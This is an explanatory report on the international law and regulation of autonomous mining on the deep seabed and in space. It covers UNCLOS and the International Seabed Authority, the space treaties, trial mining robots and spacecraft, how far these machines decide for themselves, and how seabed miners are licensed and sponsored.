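# Governing Autonomous Mining of the Deep Seabed and Outer Space

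## The seabed and outer space as shared territory

The deep seabed and outer space both lie beyond the territory of any state. Most governments have joined treaties that bar countries from annexing the ocean floor far from their coasts or any part of the Moon. Both places hold minerals that companies and governments want. Machines will do most of the mining, with very few people on site, under several kilometres of water or hundreds of thousands of kilometres from Earth. They will make some choices between human instructions, and the degree to which a machine does this is its autonomy.

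The main treaty for the seabed is the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), and the main treaty for space is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Part XI of UNCLOS, which a 1994 Agreement modified, covers the Area, which means the seabed, ocean floor and subsoil beyond the limits of national jurisdiction. The International Seabed Authority (ISA), an intergovernmental body in Kingston, Jamaica, regulates mining there. Only seabed law has an international regulator that licenses miners, and most of the other differences between seabed law and space law follow from that.

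### What miners want from each place

Seabed prospectors look mainly for polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that lie loose or half-buried on the abyssal seabed and contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The British scientific expedition *Challenger* found them in 1873. They lie mainly in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, in the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026), a report on the ISA's July meetings, describes two other kinds of deposit. Cobalt-rich crusts build up on underwater mountains and contain cobalt, nickel, copper, molybdenum and rare earth elements. Polymetallic sulphides form around hydrothermal vents and contain copper, zinc, lead, silver and gold. A vehicle can gather nodules by driving over them but would have to detach crusts and sulphides from the rock,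 which is one reason nodules attract the most interest.

The list of resources in space is more speculative. Ice would be useful soonest. It sits in permanently shadowed craters near the lunar poles, and a crew could drink the water or split it into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket fuel. Lunar soil could serve as building material and radiation shielding, and its minerals contain oxygen. The soil also holds traces of helium-3, a rare form of helium deposited by the solar wind. Laboratories use helium-3 to reach temperatures close to absolute zero, and physicists have long proposed it as a fusion fuel. Asteroids contain iron, nickel and platinum-group metals. Lawyers group all of these as space resources, meaning materials extracted in space.

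Deep-sea nodules are worth mining only if somebody ships the metal ashore and sells it, so a regulator can see a price and take a share. Much of what the Moon offers is most valuable where it is mined, because water from lunar ice, for example, does not have to be launched from Earth. A lunar base that uses its own ice may never sell anything, so a regulator may have no sale price from which to calculate a share.

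### Common heritage

The legal idea behind the seabed regime goes back to 1967, when Arvid Pardo, Malta's delegate, spoke to the UN General Assembly about the mineral wealth of the ocean floor. Pecoraro and Shah (2026), in *Governance Challenges of Deep Seabed Mining*, recount that Pardo expected a free-for-all would enrich a few developed states and lead to great-power competition and eventually war. In 1970 the General Assembly declared the international seabed the common heritage of mankind (now usually "humankind"), and UNCLOS made this treaty law.

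Article 137, in the United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*, bars states from claiming sovereignty over any part of the Area, and bars states, companies and people from appropriating any of it. All rights in the minerals belong to humankind as a whole, and the ISA acts on its behalf. People may acquire and sell the minerals once they have been mined, but only under Part XI and the ISA's rules, and states must not recognise a title obtained any other way. Common heritage is therefore compatible with mining, under an arrangement that resembles a trust with the ISA as trustee.

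Two further articles set out the ISA's duties as trustee. Article 140 requires activities in the Area to benefit humankind as a whole, with particular regard to developing states, and requires the ISA to provide for equitable sharing of "financial and other economic benefits". Article 145 requires the ISA to adopt rules that protect the marine environment from harmful effects, including those from drilling, dredging, excavation and waste disposal. Pecoraro and Shah interpret both duties as conditions the ISA must meet before anyone mines. Governments disagree about how much that demands in practice. By the end of July 2026, 46 states had called for a moratorium or a precautionary pause, while other ISA members complained that the mining rules were taking too long.

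The Area begins where national jurisdiction ends, and that boundary is not fixed either. A coastal state can claim seabed beyond 200 nautical miles if it shows that its continental shelf extends that far. Pecoraro and Shah point out that more than fifty such submissions still await a decision from the UN commission that examines them. A site that counts as common heritage today could turn out to be part of a state's continental shelf.

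Industrialised states disliked the 1982 version of Part XI, and several passed national rules instead and recognised one another's seabed claims. The 1994 Agreement made concessions to bring them in. It changed the ISA's institutions and decision-making, limited the costs to member states, and rewrote the financial terms. UNCLOS had fixed royalty rates in an annex. The Agreement replaced them with a requirement that payments fall within the range usual for mining on land, which left the ISA to negotiate the actual figures. Pecoraro and Shah judge that the Agreement significantly diluted the provisions meant to secure developing states a part in the mining. It kept the core of common heritage, which is the ban on sovereignty, the ISA's role as agent for humankind and the duty to share.

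Most UNCLOS parties have also joined the Agreement, though a few that ratified UNCLOS before 1994 have not. The United States signed the Agreement but never ratified UNCLOS, and it now lets seabed miners seek permission under its own law.

### How the ISA works

Every party to UNCLOS is automatically a member of the ISA. The Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) puts the membership at 171 states and the European Union. All members sit in the Assembly, which sets general policy and the budget and gives final approval to regulations.

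The Council does most of the negotiating. The Assembly elects its 36 members, partly by economic interest. Some seats go to large consumers or importers of the metals, some to the states that have invested most in seabed mining, and some to major exporters of the same metals from mines on land, including at least two developing states whose economies depend heavily on those exports. Other seats go to developing states with special interests, and the rest are used to balance geographic representation. The Council can therefore include both countries whose mines on land stand to lose from seabed mining and countries whose companies want to start it. It adopts regulations before they go to the Assembly and supervises the regime.

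The Legal and Technical Commission, 41 experts whom the Council elects, does the technical work. It reviews each plan of work, the proposal that the ISA must approve before anyone explores or mines. It also supervises activities at sea, assesses environmental effects and advises the Council. In July 2026 its chair, Sissel Eriksen, told the Council that the commission needed more administrative and technical support to keep up with its workload. A Finance Committee advises on the budget, and a Secretariat under Secretary-General Leticia Carvalho of Brazil runs the organisation from day to day.

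Two of the ISA's organs, the Enterprise and the Economic and Planning Commission, are still in development. The Enterprise is supposed to be the ISA's own mining company, which would explore, mine, process and sell on behalf of the international community. So far it has an interim director-general but no mine. Disputes go outside the ISA, to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea.

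So far the ISA has licensed only exploration. It adopted exploration regulations for nodules in 2000, for sulphides in 2010 and for crusts in 2012. It has granted 31 exploration contracts, covering about 1.5 million square kilometres, to 22 contractors, which are companies, agencies and states. Each contractor needs a sponsoring state, an UNCLOS party that vouches for it. Commercial mining requires exploitation regulations, which are still in draft. The Council worked on the third version of the consolidated text in July 2026 but did not finish it, and talks continue into 2027. Eriksen reported that many contractors were spending much less on exploration than they had projected and blamed the missing regulations.

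### The Outer Space Treaty

Space law has wide membership and few institutions. The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025) counted 116 parties to the Outer Space Treaty at the start of that year, and Malaysia ratified it in October. The United Nations (2002) prints the treaty alongside the four that followed it. Six of its articles carry most of the weight for mining:

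- **Article I:** Every state is free to explore and use space on an equal footing, and must do so for the benefit and in the interests of all countries.
- **Article II:** No state may make any part of space its own, whether by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying the place, or by any other means.
- **Article VI:** States bear international responsibility for what their companies do in space as well as for what their agencies do, and the "appropriate" state must authorise each company's activities and keep supervising them.
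- **Article VII:** A launching state, meaning one that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it, is liable for damage that the object does to another party or its people.
- **Article VIII:** The state that has an object on its registry keeps jurisdiction and control over it in space, and sending the object there does not change who owns it.
- **Article IX:** States must have due regard to one another's interests, avoid harmful contamination, and consult before any activity that they expect could harmfully interfere with others.

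None of the six mentions mining. Article II plainly stops a government from annexing a crater. The most contested point in the law of space resources is whether it also stops a company from owning the ice it digs out of that crater. Several states have passed laws that let their companies own what they extract. Russia argued in April 2026, at the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, that such laws violate Article II.

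### The Moon Agreement

The UN General Assembly adopted the Moon Agreement in 1979, which would have brought the Moon much closer to the seabed model. Article 11 declares the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind. It rules out property in the surface, the subsurface or "natural resources in place", and adds that landing vehicles or building stations creates no ownership of the ground beneath them. The words "in place" leave room to argue that a miner may own ice once it is out of the ground. A separate article lets parties use suitable quantities of lunar minerals to support their missions in the course of scientific work.

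For anything larger, Article 11 commits the parties to set up an international regime for exploiting lunar resources "as such exploitation is about to become feasible". The regime's purposes would include orderly and safe development, rational management, and an equitable sharing of the benefits, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that contributed to exploring the Moon. Nobody has set up that regime, so the Moon is common heritage for the parties to the agreement but has no counterpart to the ISA.

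The Moon Agreement also has very few parties. The depositary's list, the United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon*, shows 17, including Australia, the Netherlands, Mexico and Kazakhstan. France and India signed but never ratified it, and the United States, Russia and China did neither. Saudi Arabia gave notice in January 2023 and left a year later, which McGill University's *The Moon Agreement* identifies as the first withdrawal from any of the five UN space treaties. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon* shows no further departures. It lists Colombia as a party, apparently by mistake, because Colombia told the UN in April 2026 that it belongs to three of the five treaties and did not name the Moon Agreement among them.

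Saudi Arabia signed the Artemis Accords less than six months before it gave notice of its withdrawal from the Moon Agreement. The Accords are a non-binding, US-led set of principles for civil space exploration, and their signatories accept that extracting space resources is not in itself national appropriation. Uzbekistan became the 77th country to sign on 19 October 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). The Accords have drawn more than four times as many states as the Moon Agreement, which is binding and provides for sharing the proceeds of extraction.

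Diplomats have not entirely abandoned the older model. At the April 2026 session, the Netherlands invited every state to ratify all five treaties, and Greece suggested that the working group on space resources could draw on the ISA. American and Canadian delegates spoke of the "four core" treaties, which exclude the Moon Agreement, and the United States said that space needs no further binding agreements. Both sides can cite the ISA's record, which shows that states can agree on a single licensing body for a shared place and then negotiate for years over the terms of the first mine.

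### The two regimes compared

| | The Area | Outer space |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the resource? | Humankind, with the ISA acting for it. Miners may own and sell recovered minerals only under the ISA's rules. | No state may own the place. States dispute whether a miner may own what it extracts. |
| Who licenses? | The ISA, by contract with an operator that a state sponsors. | The "appropriate" state. There is no international licensing body. |
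| Who inspects? | The ISA, under a scheme still in negotiation. Sponsoring states must also secure compliance. | The authorising state. Other parties may visit installations on celestial bodies, on a reciprocal basis and with notice. |
| Who pays for harm? | The contractor, for damage from its wrongful acts. The sponsoring state, only if damage results from a failure in its own duties. | The launching state or states. |
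| Who shares the proceeds? | Humankind, through the ISA, which has not agreed on a formula. | Nobody has a defined share. The 17 Moon Agreement parties have promised to negotiate one. |

### Where the machines fit

These treaties place every duty on a state, an international organisation, or a natural or legal person, and treat machines as objects that someone owns, registers, installs or must remove. The drafters did foresee operations without crews. The Moon Agreement allows "manned and unmanned stations" and applies the general arrangements for returning space objects to vehicles found outside their intended location. UNCLOS requires operators to give notice of seabed installations and to maintain permanent warnings of their presence. But none of these provisions deals with machines that choose their own routes.

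Autonomy makes no difference to much of the law. A nodule collector that steers itself is still the contractor's collector, and the state of registry keeps jurisdiction over a lunar rover whether a person or a program is driving. Difficulty arises where a duty depends on what somebody did or how closely somebody was watching. A seabed contractor is liable for damage from "wrongful acts", so if software drives a collector into a protected zone, a tribunal would have to decide whose act that was and what made it wrongful. A sponsoring state escapes liability if it has taken "all necessary and appropriate measures" to secure compliance, which could require a great deal or very little when the operator updates the software after the licence is granted. In space, "continuing supervision" might mean an official with live data and a stop command, or one who reads an annual report.

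These consequences follow from applying the treaties' wording to the way the machines will work, and are not stated in the treaties themselves. The question for both regimes is whether duties written for states and persons can still govern a mine when no person takes the operating decisions and, if they cannot, what licences, monitoring, liability rules and payment terms would have to add.

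## The mining machines and how much they decide for themselves

Nobody yet mines the deep seabed or the Moon commercially. Companies and space agencies have tested only prototypes, and so far the most independent ones have collected the least. People on a ship drove the seabed collector that gathered thousands of tonnes, while the robots and spacecraft that took samples when nobody could watch and intervene in time have each brought back a pound or less. A company that promises large-scale mining without operators is promising something no machine has yet done.

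### From the seabed to the ship

Many companies plan to suck nodules off the seabed with a tracked vehicle and lift them up a pipe. NORI (2022) describes such a system in the environmental impact statement for a trial that year. Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, holds an ISA exploration contract in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. The offshore contractor Allseas built the equipment and ran it from a converted drill ship, the *Hidden Gem*.

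The collector was 12 metres long and 6 metres wide. It weighed at least 80 tonnes in air but about 14 on the seabed. Nozzles at the front shot water along a curved surface, and the flow followed the curve and lifted nodules with it. NORI expected this to disturb the top 10 to 15 centimetres of sediment. Inside the vehicle, a screen rejected lumps wider than 80 millimetres, and a hopper separated out most of the sediment, which left through a diffuser at the back.

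The nodules then passed through a 500-metre flexible hose to the foot of a steel riser pipe that hung from the ship. Another line injected compressed air into the riser at a depth of 2,500 metres, and the bubbles lifted the mixture of nodules, mud and water to the surface. On board, a cyclone and a shaking table separated the nodules from the mixture. A return pipe carried the remaining water and sediment back down to 1,200 metres.

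People decided where the collector went and when. Before the trial, engineers mapped the site, picked a fairly flat test field of 2 by 4 kilometres and set the collector's tracks, run times and speeds. During the trial, operators in a control van on deck monitored the collector's data and adjusted its movements. Other operators steered a smaller remotely operated vehicle, which surveyed the ground and connected the hose.

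Most of the automatic controls kept the equipment within settings that people had chosen. Software on the collector ran the tracks, thrusters, pumps and collecting head. The ship's positioning system followed the collector using acoustic beacons on the seabed. Sensors in the riser measured the flow so the crew could tell whether enough air was going in to keep nodules from sinking back down the pipe. If the hose pulled too hard on the collector, a relief valve would release it without waiting for an operator.

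### Two trials on a cable

In April 2021, in the first of the recent trials, the Belgian company Global Sea Mineral Resources (GSR) lowered a collector, Patania II, to about 4,500 metres in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. The machine was quarter-scale, according to *MiningImpact logbook 2021* (2021), the expedition diary of Germany's Federal Institute for Geosciences and Natural Resources (BGR). A 5-kilometre cable supplied power and two-way communications, Mining Magazine reported in *GSR collects deep-sea nodules*. *Metal-rich nodules collected from seabed during important technology trial*, published by GSR's parent company, DEME, explained that the vehicle had no riser to lift nodules to the surface because the trial tested only the collector.

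GEOMAR, a German ocean research centre whose scientists monitored the plume, describes the vehicle as remotely operated. It covered about 20 kilometres in 41 hours, an average of 0.14 metres a second, or roughly a tenth of walking pace.

The cable system also caused GSR's worst setbacks. GSR called off a planned 2019 test of Patania II, according to the final report of the European research project that was to monitor it (JPI Oceans, 2023). Then on 25 April 2021 a lifting point separated, leaving the 25-tonne machine stranded more than 4 kilometres down, as Engineering News' *Mining robot stranded on Pacific Ocean floor in deep-sea mining trial* reported. GSR surveyed it with a remotely operated vehicle and recovered it on 29 April, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *Deep-seabed Mining Robot Patania II Successfully Reconnected*. The failure was expensive, but a collector that gets its power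 and commands through a cable simply stops when it loses the cable, whereas a battery-powered vehicle that loses contact keeps working unless somebody has programmed it to do otherwise.

The 2022 trial tested all the parts together. *NORI Test Mining* (McLachlan, 2024) dates it to between 19 September and 10 November and lists an emergency shutdown among its stages. On the first run, MarineLink reported, engineers drove the collector 147 metres in an hour along a preset path and gathered 14 tonnes of nodules, which took 12 minutes to reach the ship. By the end, according to Allseas' *Trial run concludes with record haul*, engineers had driven it more than 83 kilometres, with a team of 130 on board, and collected an estimated 4,500 tonnes. More than 3,000 tonnes went up the riser. The companies, which supplied all of these tonnages, left the other 1,500 on the seabed on purpose, according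 to Offshore Engineer's *TMC's NORI, Allseas Lift 3,000t of Seabed Nodules from Pacific Ocean*.

During the trial on 12 October, the airlift sent up a surge of water that overwhelmed the cyclone separator when the crew first switched it on. The International Seabed Authority (2023) recorded in its investigation that seawater carrying sediment and nodule fragments overflowed. NORI's design had included a valve to divert the flow past the separator in a sudden overload. The Metals Company called the overflow minor and said that the crew stopped the run "when safe to do so", according to Newshub's *Greenpeace calls for global ban after leaked footage shows mining waste* (2023).

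An operator can halt the collector almost at once but must then wait for the riser to empty. The riser still holds up to 12 minutes' worth of nodules, and cutting the air would let them fall back down the pipe.

Allseas and The Metals Company now plan a commercial system with two collectors and a capacity of 3 million wet tonnes a year. Commissioning is due to start in the fourth quarter of 2027 (Offshore Engineer, *TMC, Allseas Ink Deal for First Commercial Deep-Sea Nodule Recovery System*). The Metals Company also needs a US permit and expected a decision by mid-December 2026 (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

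The analyst Michael Barnard, in *Seabed Mining's Low Costs Depend on Unrealistic Fleet Productivity* (2026), puts the pilot's sustained rate at 86.4 tons an hour and its total lift at 3,021 wet tons, about 35 hours' work. Running nonstop for a year at that rate, the pilot would produce about 757,000 tons, less than The Metals Company's initial target of 1 million. The commercial collectors will have to work faster and stop less often, which gives operators a reason to hand more of the steering to software.

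### Robots without a cable

Impossible Metals, a Californian start-up, wants to mine without the cable, tracks and riser. Its next vehicle, Eureka III, sinks and rises by changing its buoyancy and hovers over the seabed. Cameras and AI software identify nodules, and 16 robotic arms pick them up, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Review of the environmental impact statement* (2026). The vehicle then carries them to the ship. The claws still reach a few centimetres into the sediment, but they pick up individual nodules and leave the surface layer mostly in place.

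Unlike the controls on the Allseas collector, the software has to determine whether each object is a nodule and whether an animal lives on it, then either pick it up or pass over it. The company's main environmental argument is that the robot will leave inhabited nodules alone. That depends on an image classifier that nobody checks as it works, so if it mistakes a small sponge for bare rock, the arm removes the sponge.

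Impossible Metals announced in 2024 that Eureka II had worked autonomously at a depth of one mile, which it called the first deep-water dive by an autonomous vehicle designed for mineral harvesting. Later that year the robot demonstrated most of a mining mission to guests in Collingwood, Ontario, according to Uncrewed Systems' *Impossible Metals’ Eureka underwater miner*. During 2026 the four-tonne vehicle found and approached its ship off Nova Scotia, and an automated arm hauled it aboard. Recovery has long been the riskiest and most expensive stage of such missions, according to Wojciechowska (2026), *Przełom w robotyce głębinowej. Eureka II samodzielnie wraca na pokład statku*.

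In September 2026 an Impossible Metals robot descended below 4,000 metres in the Pacific, collected about 450 grams of nodules and returned. *Impossible Metals Tests AI Autonomous Deep Sea Mining Robot* (Marine Technology News, 2026) relies on the company's account of the test. The test was a real engineering step because the robot directed itself throughout and worked at mining depth, but the Allseas system lifted nearly seven million times as much.

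Eight months before that dive, the company's chief executive, Oliver Gunasekara, told a committee of the US Congress that "The technology is ready" (Gunasekara (2026)), but the schedule for Eureka III suggests otherwise. Impossible Metals (2025) planned to test the vehicle in the German contract area in January or February 2026, and the test is now planned for the third quarter of 2027. The company was still building the vehicle in February 2026, when BGR, which holds the contract and will monitor the effects, sent its impact statement to the ISA. The test would last four days and cover an area of 250 by 45 metres. The ISA's secretariat asked BGR for more detail on several points, including the vehicle's readiness, its sensors and "overall system control".

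A newer company, MOBY Robotics, wants to automate the surface as well. Trauthwein (2026), in *MOBY Robotics*, dates its creation to 2025 and describes it as entering the field of autonomous subsea robot swarms. According to Nexithon Technologies' *MOBY Robotics Has a Robot That Works at 685 Meters* (2026), an article written for investors, the design combines small crawlers with a skip hoist and an autonomous surface platform. The company reports that its crawler landed at 685 metres on 23 October 2026 and came back up. That is about 15% of the depth of a typical nodule field. Its next campaign, in December, will only map the seabed.

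### What a cable is worth

A signal's round trip between a person and a distant machine takes twice the distance between them divided by the signal's speed. Multiplying that time by the machine's speed gives the distance the machine covers before an answer can arrive.

Light in an optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a message goes down a 5-kilometre cable and back in 0.05 milliseconds. Radio waves fade out within metres in seawater, so an untethered vehicle has to rely on sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres a second. From 4,500 metres down, a signal takes 3 seconds to reach the ship, and an order takes another 3 to come back.

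| Link | Round trip | Distance covered at 0.5 metres a second |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre in a 5-kilometre cable | 0.05 milliseconds | 0.025 millimetres |
| Sound from 4,500 metres down | 6 seconds | 3 metres |
| Radio to the Moon | 2.6 seconds | 1.3 metres |
| Radio to an asteroid 0.1 astronomical units away | 100 seconds | 50 metres |

An astronomical unit is the average distance between the Earth and the Sun, about 150 million kilometres. The figures do not include the time a person needs to notice a problem and react, which would often be longer than the 6 seconds.

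An acoustic link's low data rate is a harder limit than its six-second delay, which would not by itself prevent somebody from driving a slow collector. Acoustic links over such distances carry perhaps a few thousand bits a second, while a fibre carries live video from several cameras with capacity to spare. Even at 10,000 bits a second, a compressed 100-kilobyte photograph takes 80 seconds to send, during which a vehicle moving at half a metre a second travels 40 metres.

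A cable lets an operator on the ship see what the machine is doing and judge it in time to step in. Without one, the operator could still send a short order to stop or surface, but would lack the evidence for deciding to send it. The operator gets only brief status messages during the dive and receives the full record when the vehicle comes up.

The cable also supplies power. NORI's collector drew about 1 megawatt, far more than batteries could supply for long on a vehicle of this kind, which partly explains why untethered designs pick up nodules one by one instead of running large pumps. But with untethered vehicles, the ship does not have to follow each one, several can work at once, and no riser sends sediment back into the ocean's middle depths.

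### Asteroids and the Moon

The Moon is close enough for people on Earth to drive a rover there by radio, as a Soviet crew did in 1973 when it steered Lunokhod 2 across 39 kilometres. Signal delay is therefore a weak reason for autonomy on the Moon. Lack of contact is a better reason, because a machine on the far side or deep in a polar crater needs a relay satellite to communicate with Earth. China's Chang'e 5 lander collected samples from the near side in 2020 with about 1,000 commands from the ground. Chang'e 6 needed only about 400 to do the same on the far side in 2024, because its engineers had moved more of the sequence into onboard software.

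Operators have less choice about autonomy at asteroids, because radio signals take too long for them to steer a landing from Earth. When Japan's Hayabusa2 first touched down on the asteroid Ryugu, in February 2019, a signal took about 19 minutes to travel one way. Controllers had dropped a reflective marker on the surface months earlier, and they approved the final approach from Earth. For about the last 45 metres, the spacecraft tracked the marker, measured its own height with lasers and lined itself up with the ground. It then fired a small projectile into the surface and caught some of the debris. After a second landing that July, it brought 5.4 grams of material back to Earth.

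The team behind NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft had planned to land within a 50-metre circle, but the asteroid Bennu was so strewn with boulders that the best site was about 16 metres wide. The engineers therefore loaded a map of hazards and a catalogue of surface features onto the spacecraft. On 20 October 2020 it compared its camera images with the catalogue to work out its position, and it would have backed away on its own if it had predicted a landing on dangerous ground. Signals took 37 minutes to travel to Earth and back, so at its descent speed of about 10 centimetres a second, the spacecraft would have covered more than 200 metres before any correction from Earth arrived.

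People took over again once there was time. Stones had wedged the collector's lid open and material was leaking out, so the team decided over the following days to store the sample early. The capsule returned 121.6 grams in 2023. In both missions, people studied a single site for months before handing the spacecraft a narrow task that lasted a few hours. A mining company would have to repeat that task thousands of times, at a cost that sales of metal or water could cover.

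Machines that dig in bulk are further behind. NASA's ISRU Pilot Excavator, or IPEx (ISRU stands for in-situ resource utilisation, the use of local materials), scoops soil with hollow drums. The drums turn in opposite directions so that the digging forces cancel and don't drag the light robot across the ground. Its designers aim for it to dig 10 tonnes of lunar soil in one lunar day, but they have tested it only on Earth. In a 2025 NASA contest, university teams wrote software to let a simulated IPEx map terrain by itself. That March a NASA drill reached the Moon on a commercial lander, but the lander tipped over and the drill never reached the soil.

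Interlune, a Seattle company that wants to sell lunar helium-3, showed a full-size excavator prototype in 2025. It says the machine is designed to take in 100 tonnes of soil an hour. The company's first planned step at the time was to use a camera to estimate how much helium-3 the soil contains. AstroForge, a Californian company that wants to mine platinum-group metals, launched its Odin spacecraft in February 2025 to photograph an asteroid, but lost contact with it within about a day. AstroForge had already announced a successor, Vestri, which is meant to land on an asteroid.

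### A scale of autonomy

Engineers have ranked machines by independence since at least 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed ten levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Their scale runs from a person who does everything to a computer that acts and ignores the person. For mining, five steps are enough, with the dividing line at the point where nobody can watch and intervene in time:

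- **Driven:** a person controls each movement.
- **Assisted:** a person steers while software holds settings such as pump speed.
- **Supervised:** software carries out a plan while a person watches live and can stop it.
- **Dispatched:** a person approves a mission, and software chooses the actions until it ends.
- **Self-directed:** software also chooses which missions to run.

The placements below are inferences from how the operators and other observers describe the machines.

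| Machine | Autonomy | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Patania II (GSR) | Driven | Seabed trial in 2021, without a riser |
| Allseas collector (The Metals Company) | Assisted | Full pilot system in 2022; commercial version planned |
| Eureka II (Impossible Metals) | Dispatched | 450 grams from mining depth in 2026 |
| Eureka III (Impossible Metals) | Dispatched | Trial planned for 2027 |
| MOBY crawlers | Dispatched, if built as planned | One crawler tested at 685 metres |
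| Chang'e 6 | Supervised | Samples returned in 2024 |
| Hayabusa2, OSIRIS-REx | Dispatched while sampling | Samples returned in 2020 and 2023 |
| IPEx (NASA) | Supervised or dispatched, as a goal | Tests on Earth |
| Interlune excavator | Not settled | Prototype on Earth |
| Vestri (AstroForge) | Dispatched, as planned | Announced; predecessor lost |

No machine in the table is self-directed, though a fleet that scheduled its own dives would be. For a regulator, the larger step is from supervised to dispatched. A trained crew that can watch and take over can make up for mediocre software. Nobody can do that for a dispatched vehicle, so people make their last decision about a dive before the vehicle leaves the ship, and whoever approves the operation has to judge the software in advance.

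## Licensing a seabed miner and naming the state that answers for it

A company that wants to mine the Area needs two contracts from the ISA, one to explore a site and, years later, another to mine it. Nobody has obtained a mining contract yet. A state must sponsor the company at both stages, and it is often unclear which state that should be when the owners, money, engineers and machines come from different countries.

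### From sponsor to mine

A private company must first get a sponsorship certificate from the UNCLOS party whose nationality it holds. If another party or its nationals effectively control the company, it needs a certificate from that state too. No state has to sponsor a company, as the Seabed Disputes Chamber noted in its 2011 advisory opinion, but a state that does has a duty to make sure the company complies. Lily, Davis Mattis and colleagues (2024), in *Enforcement of Deep-Sea Mining Regulations at Sea*, describe national rules that range from minimal to optimal and warn that companies could shop around for "sponsoring States of convenience".

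Next the company submits a plan of work for exploration and pays a fee, $500,000 for nodules. An applicant for a nodule site usually has to offer enough seabed for two mines. The ISA keeps half of it as a reserved area, open only to the Enterprise, to developing states and to companies that developing states sponsor and control. An exploration contract gives exclusive rights for 15 years, and the Council can extend it by up to five years at a time. A contractor that has explored a site has priority over other applicants when it applies to mine there.

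The International Seabed Authority (ISA) had 31 exploration contracts at the end of January, 19 of them for nodules, according to its *Status of contracts for exploration and related matters* (2026). Several of the 22 contractors hold more than one. In July 2026 the Council extended three of the older contracts, held by BGR, China's seabed agency and NORI, the Nauru-sponsored subsidiary of The Metals Company. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reported objections to NORI's extension, because the ISA is in dispute with NORI over its parent's plans to mine under US law. Several states said that the extension was not a finding on whether NORI had complied.

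To get an extension, a contractor must show that it tried in good faith and that market conditions or something beyond its control kept it from moving on to mining. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Chair of the Legal and Technical Commission* (2026), every applicant blamed the lack of mining regulations. Many contractors, some near the end of their contracts, had also not reported enough about their mining technology, according to the report. The Commission may therefore know little about a machine until its owner asks to mine with it.

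The application to mine needs a second, much fuller plan of work. Under the International Seabed Authority's *Draft regulations on exploitation of Mineral resources in the Area* (2026), an applicant would have to prove that it has the money, technology and operational capability to carry out the plan with "appropriately qualified" personnel. The next words, "and adequately supervised", are in square brackets because the Council has not agreed on them. With or without those words, the requirement covers personnel, so a company could staff its ship with qualified, well-supervised technicians and still send down a vehicle whose image classifier nobody outside the company has examined.

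The Secretary-General would check and publish the application, and the Legal and Technical Commission would then assess it. The Commission would consider the results of any test mining the final rules require and whether the contract would help one operator or state monopolise the sites. It could ask for changes before making a recommendation.

The Council makes the final decision, but the 1994 Agreement makes it hard to reject a plan. When the Commission recommends approval, the plan is approved unless two-thirds of the Council members present and voting reject it, including a majority in each voting chamber. If the Council doesn't decide in time, normally within 60 days, the plan counts as approved. The Council can also approve a plan that the Commission has advised against. In practice, the Commission's experts are the main check on plans. At the Council's July 2026 meeting, a few members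 pointed out that the Commission needs experts in corporate law. For autonomous fleets, it would also need experts who can judge control software.

An approved plan becomes an exploitation contract, which needs a sponsoring state for as long as it runs. Chile and Costa Rica, which led the 2025 negotiations on sponsorship, proposed terms for a sponsor's withdrawal in the International Seabed Authority's *Template for submission of textual proposals during the 30th session* (2025). Withdrawal would take effect about six months after notice if the contractor had broken its terms and about a year after notice otherwise, though both periods are still in brackets. The contract would end if the contractor could not find a new sponsor. The departing state would still owe any obligations it had incurred as sponsor.

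### The two-year rule

If a company intends to apply for a mining contract, the 1994 Agreement lets its state of nationality ask the Council to complete the mining regulations within two years. If the Council misses that deadline and an application is pending, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" the plan of work, based on UNCLOS, the 1994 Agreement and any rules it has adopted provisionally.

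Nauru made this request on NORI's behalf in June 2021. When the two years ran out on 9 July 2023, the Council had not adopted the regulations.

Lawyers disagree about what the Council must now do if it receives an application. Read literally, the clause requires the Council to approve the plan, even one that fails to protect the marine environment as Article 145 demands. Many states therefore read it as a duty to consider the plan, which leaves the Council free to reject it. It is also unsettled whether a provisional approval entitles the company to the contract it needs to mine.

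The Council has avoided choosing between these readings. In 2023 it took the view that nobody should mine commercially before the regulations exist. It also agreed that if an application arrived before then, it would discuss the meaning of the rule at its next meeting. It aimed to adopt the regulations in 2025 but did not. According to ICAS, a think tank in Washington, it agreed on 24 July 2026 on a roadmap for the remaining work.

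The rule still applies even though the deadline has passed. Its wording does not limit it to the state that invoked it, so any company with a sponsoring state could apply before the regulations are ready. Nauru's contractor has not applied, and its parent company turned to the United States in 2025 instead. If a company did apply, the Commission would have to assess its plan without agreed standards on inspection, remote monitoring or effective control. A company could in principle seek approval for a fleet of robots under treaty provisions from 1982 and 1994.

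### Which state controls a company

Effective control determines whether a second state must sponsor a miner. It also determines who may use the reserved areas, because a company working there must be under the effective control of a developing state. UNCLOS uses the term several times but never defines it.

So far the ISA has accepted a company's registration in a state as enough to show that the state controls it. *Effective control and state sponsorship in deep seabed mining* (2024) calls this "regulatory control", because the company is incorporated in the state and subject to its laws. The alternative is "economic control", which depends on who owns and funds the company. The paper describes the current negotiations as a chance for the Council to set one definition for everyone.

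Nauru alone sponsors NORI, whose parent company is Canadian. Under an economic test, Canada might have to sponsor NORI too, and NORI might lose its claim to the reserved areas it explores.

The regulatory test is easy to apply and lets a small state take part with a foreign partner's money. But UNCLOS treats nationality and effective control as separate links, and the second adds almost nothing if registration proves both. The economic test keeps the two separate and brings in the state with the most leverage over the company. However, few developing states can finance a seabed mine, so a strict version could shut them out of the areas that UNCLOS set aside for them.

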